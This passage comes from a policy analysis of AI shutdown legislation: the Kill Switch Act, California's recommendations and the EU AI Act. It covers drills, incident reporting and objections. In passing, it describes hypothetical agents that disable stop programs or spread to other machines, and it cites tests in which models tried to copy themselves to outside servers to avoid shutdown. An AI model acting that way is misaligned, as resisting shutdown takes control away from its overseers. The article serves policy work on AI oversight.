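Outside verifiers can lose their independence if they depend on the companies they check. Rif Saurous of the testing organization METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. The recommendations suggest that the state license auditors, with the power to revoke their licenses, and consider assigning them itself. This will take time to set up, as the governor's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 just to publish the criteria that verification organizations must meet.

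The recommendations would also require companies to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days the Kill Switch Act would allow. If the reporting period had started on July 5, when OpenAI's staff found signs of a serious compromise, a 15-day limit would have expired on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 48-hour limit would have expired on July 7, the day OpenAI resumed the tests and two days before the attack began. A report by then would have given officials a chance to ask why the tests were restarting, though it would not have stopped the agents by itself.

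None of this is law yet. Lost Coast Outpost reports that legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7, and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, assess people's credit or help keep critical infrastructure safe. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

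Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the people who oversee a particular system, and it doesn't give any outside authority a way to shut that system down. Other parts of the act let regulators require companies to correct a dangerous system or withdraw it from the market, but those procedures aren't designed to stop an agent within minutes. The small firm's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, even though it could destroy all the firm's records.

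### Do the rules reflect past failures?

Past outages and attacks suggest that any shutdown rule should require a channel that does not depend on the system it stops, that operators test regularly, and that intruders cannot use. None of the texts in the table clearly contains all three requirements.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Independent channel | Drills | Protection against misuse |
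|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Not required | Not required | Limits government orders but sets no security rules for the switch |
| California's executive order | In force, but only asks for advice | Not mentioned | Asks about ongoing outside checks | Not mentioned |
| California's recommendations, as summarized by the governor and the press | Advice to legislators | Not mentioned | A demonstration of shutdown | State power applies if the company refuses to act |
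| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law | Not required | Not required | Left to a separate article on cybersecurity |

A company could apparently satisfy the House of Representatives' bill with a stop program that uses the same network and administrator accounts as the model's other systems. If an agent with administrator rights disabled that program, the bill would treat this as a covered incident and let DHS order a shutdown, but the company might no longer be able to carry it out. One added sentence could close much of this gap by requiring the shutdown mechanism to keep working even when the covered system holds administrator rights over everything around it.

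DHS would have to audit a shutdown after ordering one, but the bill requires no routine test beforehand, so the first complete test of the switch could be a real emergency. A violation caused by a technical defect wouldn't count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This could make testing less risky for companies, because one that found its switch broken during a drill would have little reason to hide the result, but it also means the switch could lawfully stay broken for a month.

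A company could practice by shutting down a model with little traffic, or by stopping its main model in a single location, since it can't turn off a popular model for everyone just for a drill. It should also test whether staff can list everything that runs the model, which OpenAI struggled to do in July. DHS could include such drills in the standards that the bill requires it to publish within 180 days, but those standards would be voluntary.

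A proposed UK amendment covers drills, as well as shutdown equipment in data centers. This equipment would act at the fourth step of the ladder, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't cover. Whether it would work against a hostile agent would depend on the same details as for a small firm's power strip, such as who can log in to it and whether it also cuts the backup supply.

The bill is also vague about speed, requiring companies to confirm a shutdown "as soon as practicable" without setting a time limit. A fixed limit might be unwise for a model that hospitals depend on, but the bill could at least require companies to measure and report how long a shutdown takes, as OpenAI has done for its own Control Room.

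### Objections and replies

A shutdown order can affect far more people than the government intends. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after learning that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

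The bill's sponsors aim to limit collateral damage by providing a range of measures, from slowing a model to shutting it down, which should let the government match its response to the incident. DHS would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules. These provisions would help, but the June episode shows that a company can carry out a narrow order only if its controls are precise enough. The requirement to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use may therefore prevent more collateral damage than the instruction to be proportionate.

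Customers also need a plan for shutdowns. If DHS shut down the model behind the small firm's agent during a database migration, the agent might stop halfway before the firm learned of the order. Bureau of AI advises companies to document what would break if each important AI system stopped, and then to rehearse the outage.

A government could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company it disliked. The bill's definition of loss of control is broad enough to make this a serious concern, because many malfunctions involve a model pursuing a goal nobody intended. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, and DHS would have to explain each order to Congress.

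Congressman Ted Lieu's office argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process, and says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. The argument has some force, since officials restricted a model without any kill-switch law, and a law with limits, reports and appeals could be better than stretching one meant for something else. But the bill would not repeal the export powers, so a government could still try to use them to avoid the new safeguards.

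Some supporters argue that a switch would also help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for the bill, says "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects companies with reliable controls to win more customers. If Beall is right, many companies should want a switch even without a law. A legal duty would still matter for companies that would rather save the money or would hesitate to use the switch on a profitable product.

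Attackers could target the switch, as they have targeted baseboard management controllers (BMCs). An intruder who took over a provider's shutdown system could interrupt every business that relied on its models. A forged government order might have the same effect if staff obeyed it without checking. The bill doesn't specify how companies should protect the switch or verify orders, and its sponsors didn't discuss either risk in their announcement. A system that can only stop one provider's models is still less dangerous if misused than a full remote console or a switch built into every chip. Requiring two people to approve a complete shutdown would reduce the danger further.

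The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can stop a model on its own machines but not copies that others have downloaded or stolen. Under the bill, DHS must consider how companies release their models' weights when it decides whom to cover, but no rule can recall copies that others already have. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

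Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which backs the bill, cites controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. These tests are a good reason to have a switch and to use it before any copies leave the developer's machines. The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, so an earlier stop would depend on the company's own staff. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, another supporter, calls the bill a step in the right direction and says that superintelligent AI will require more work.
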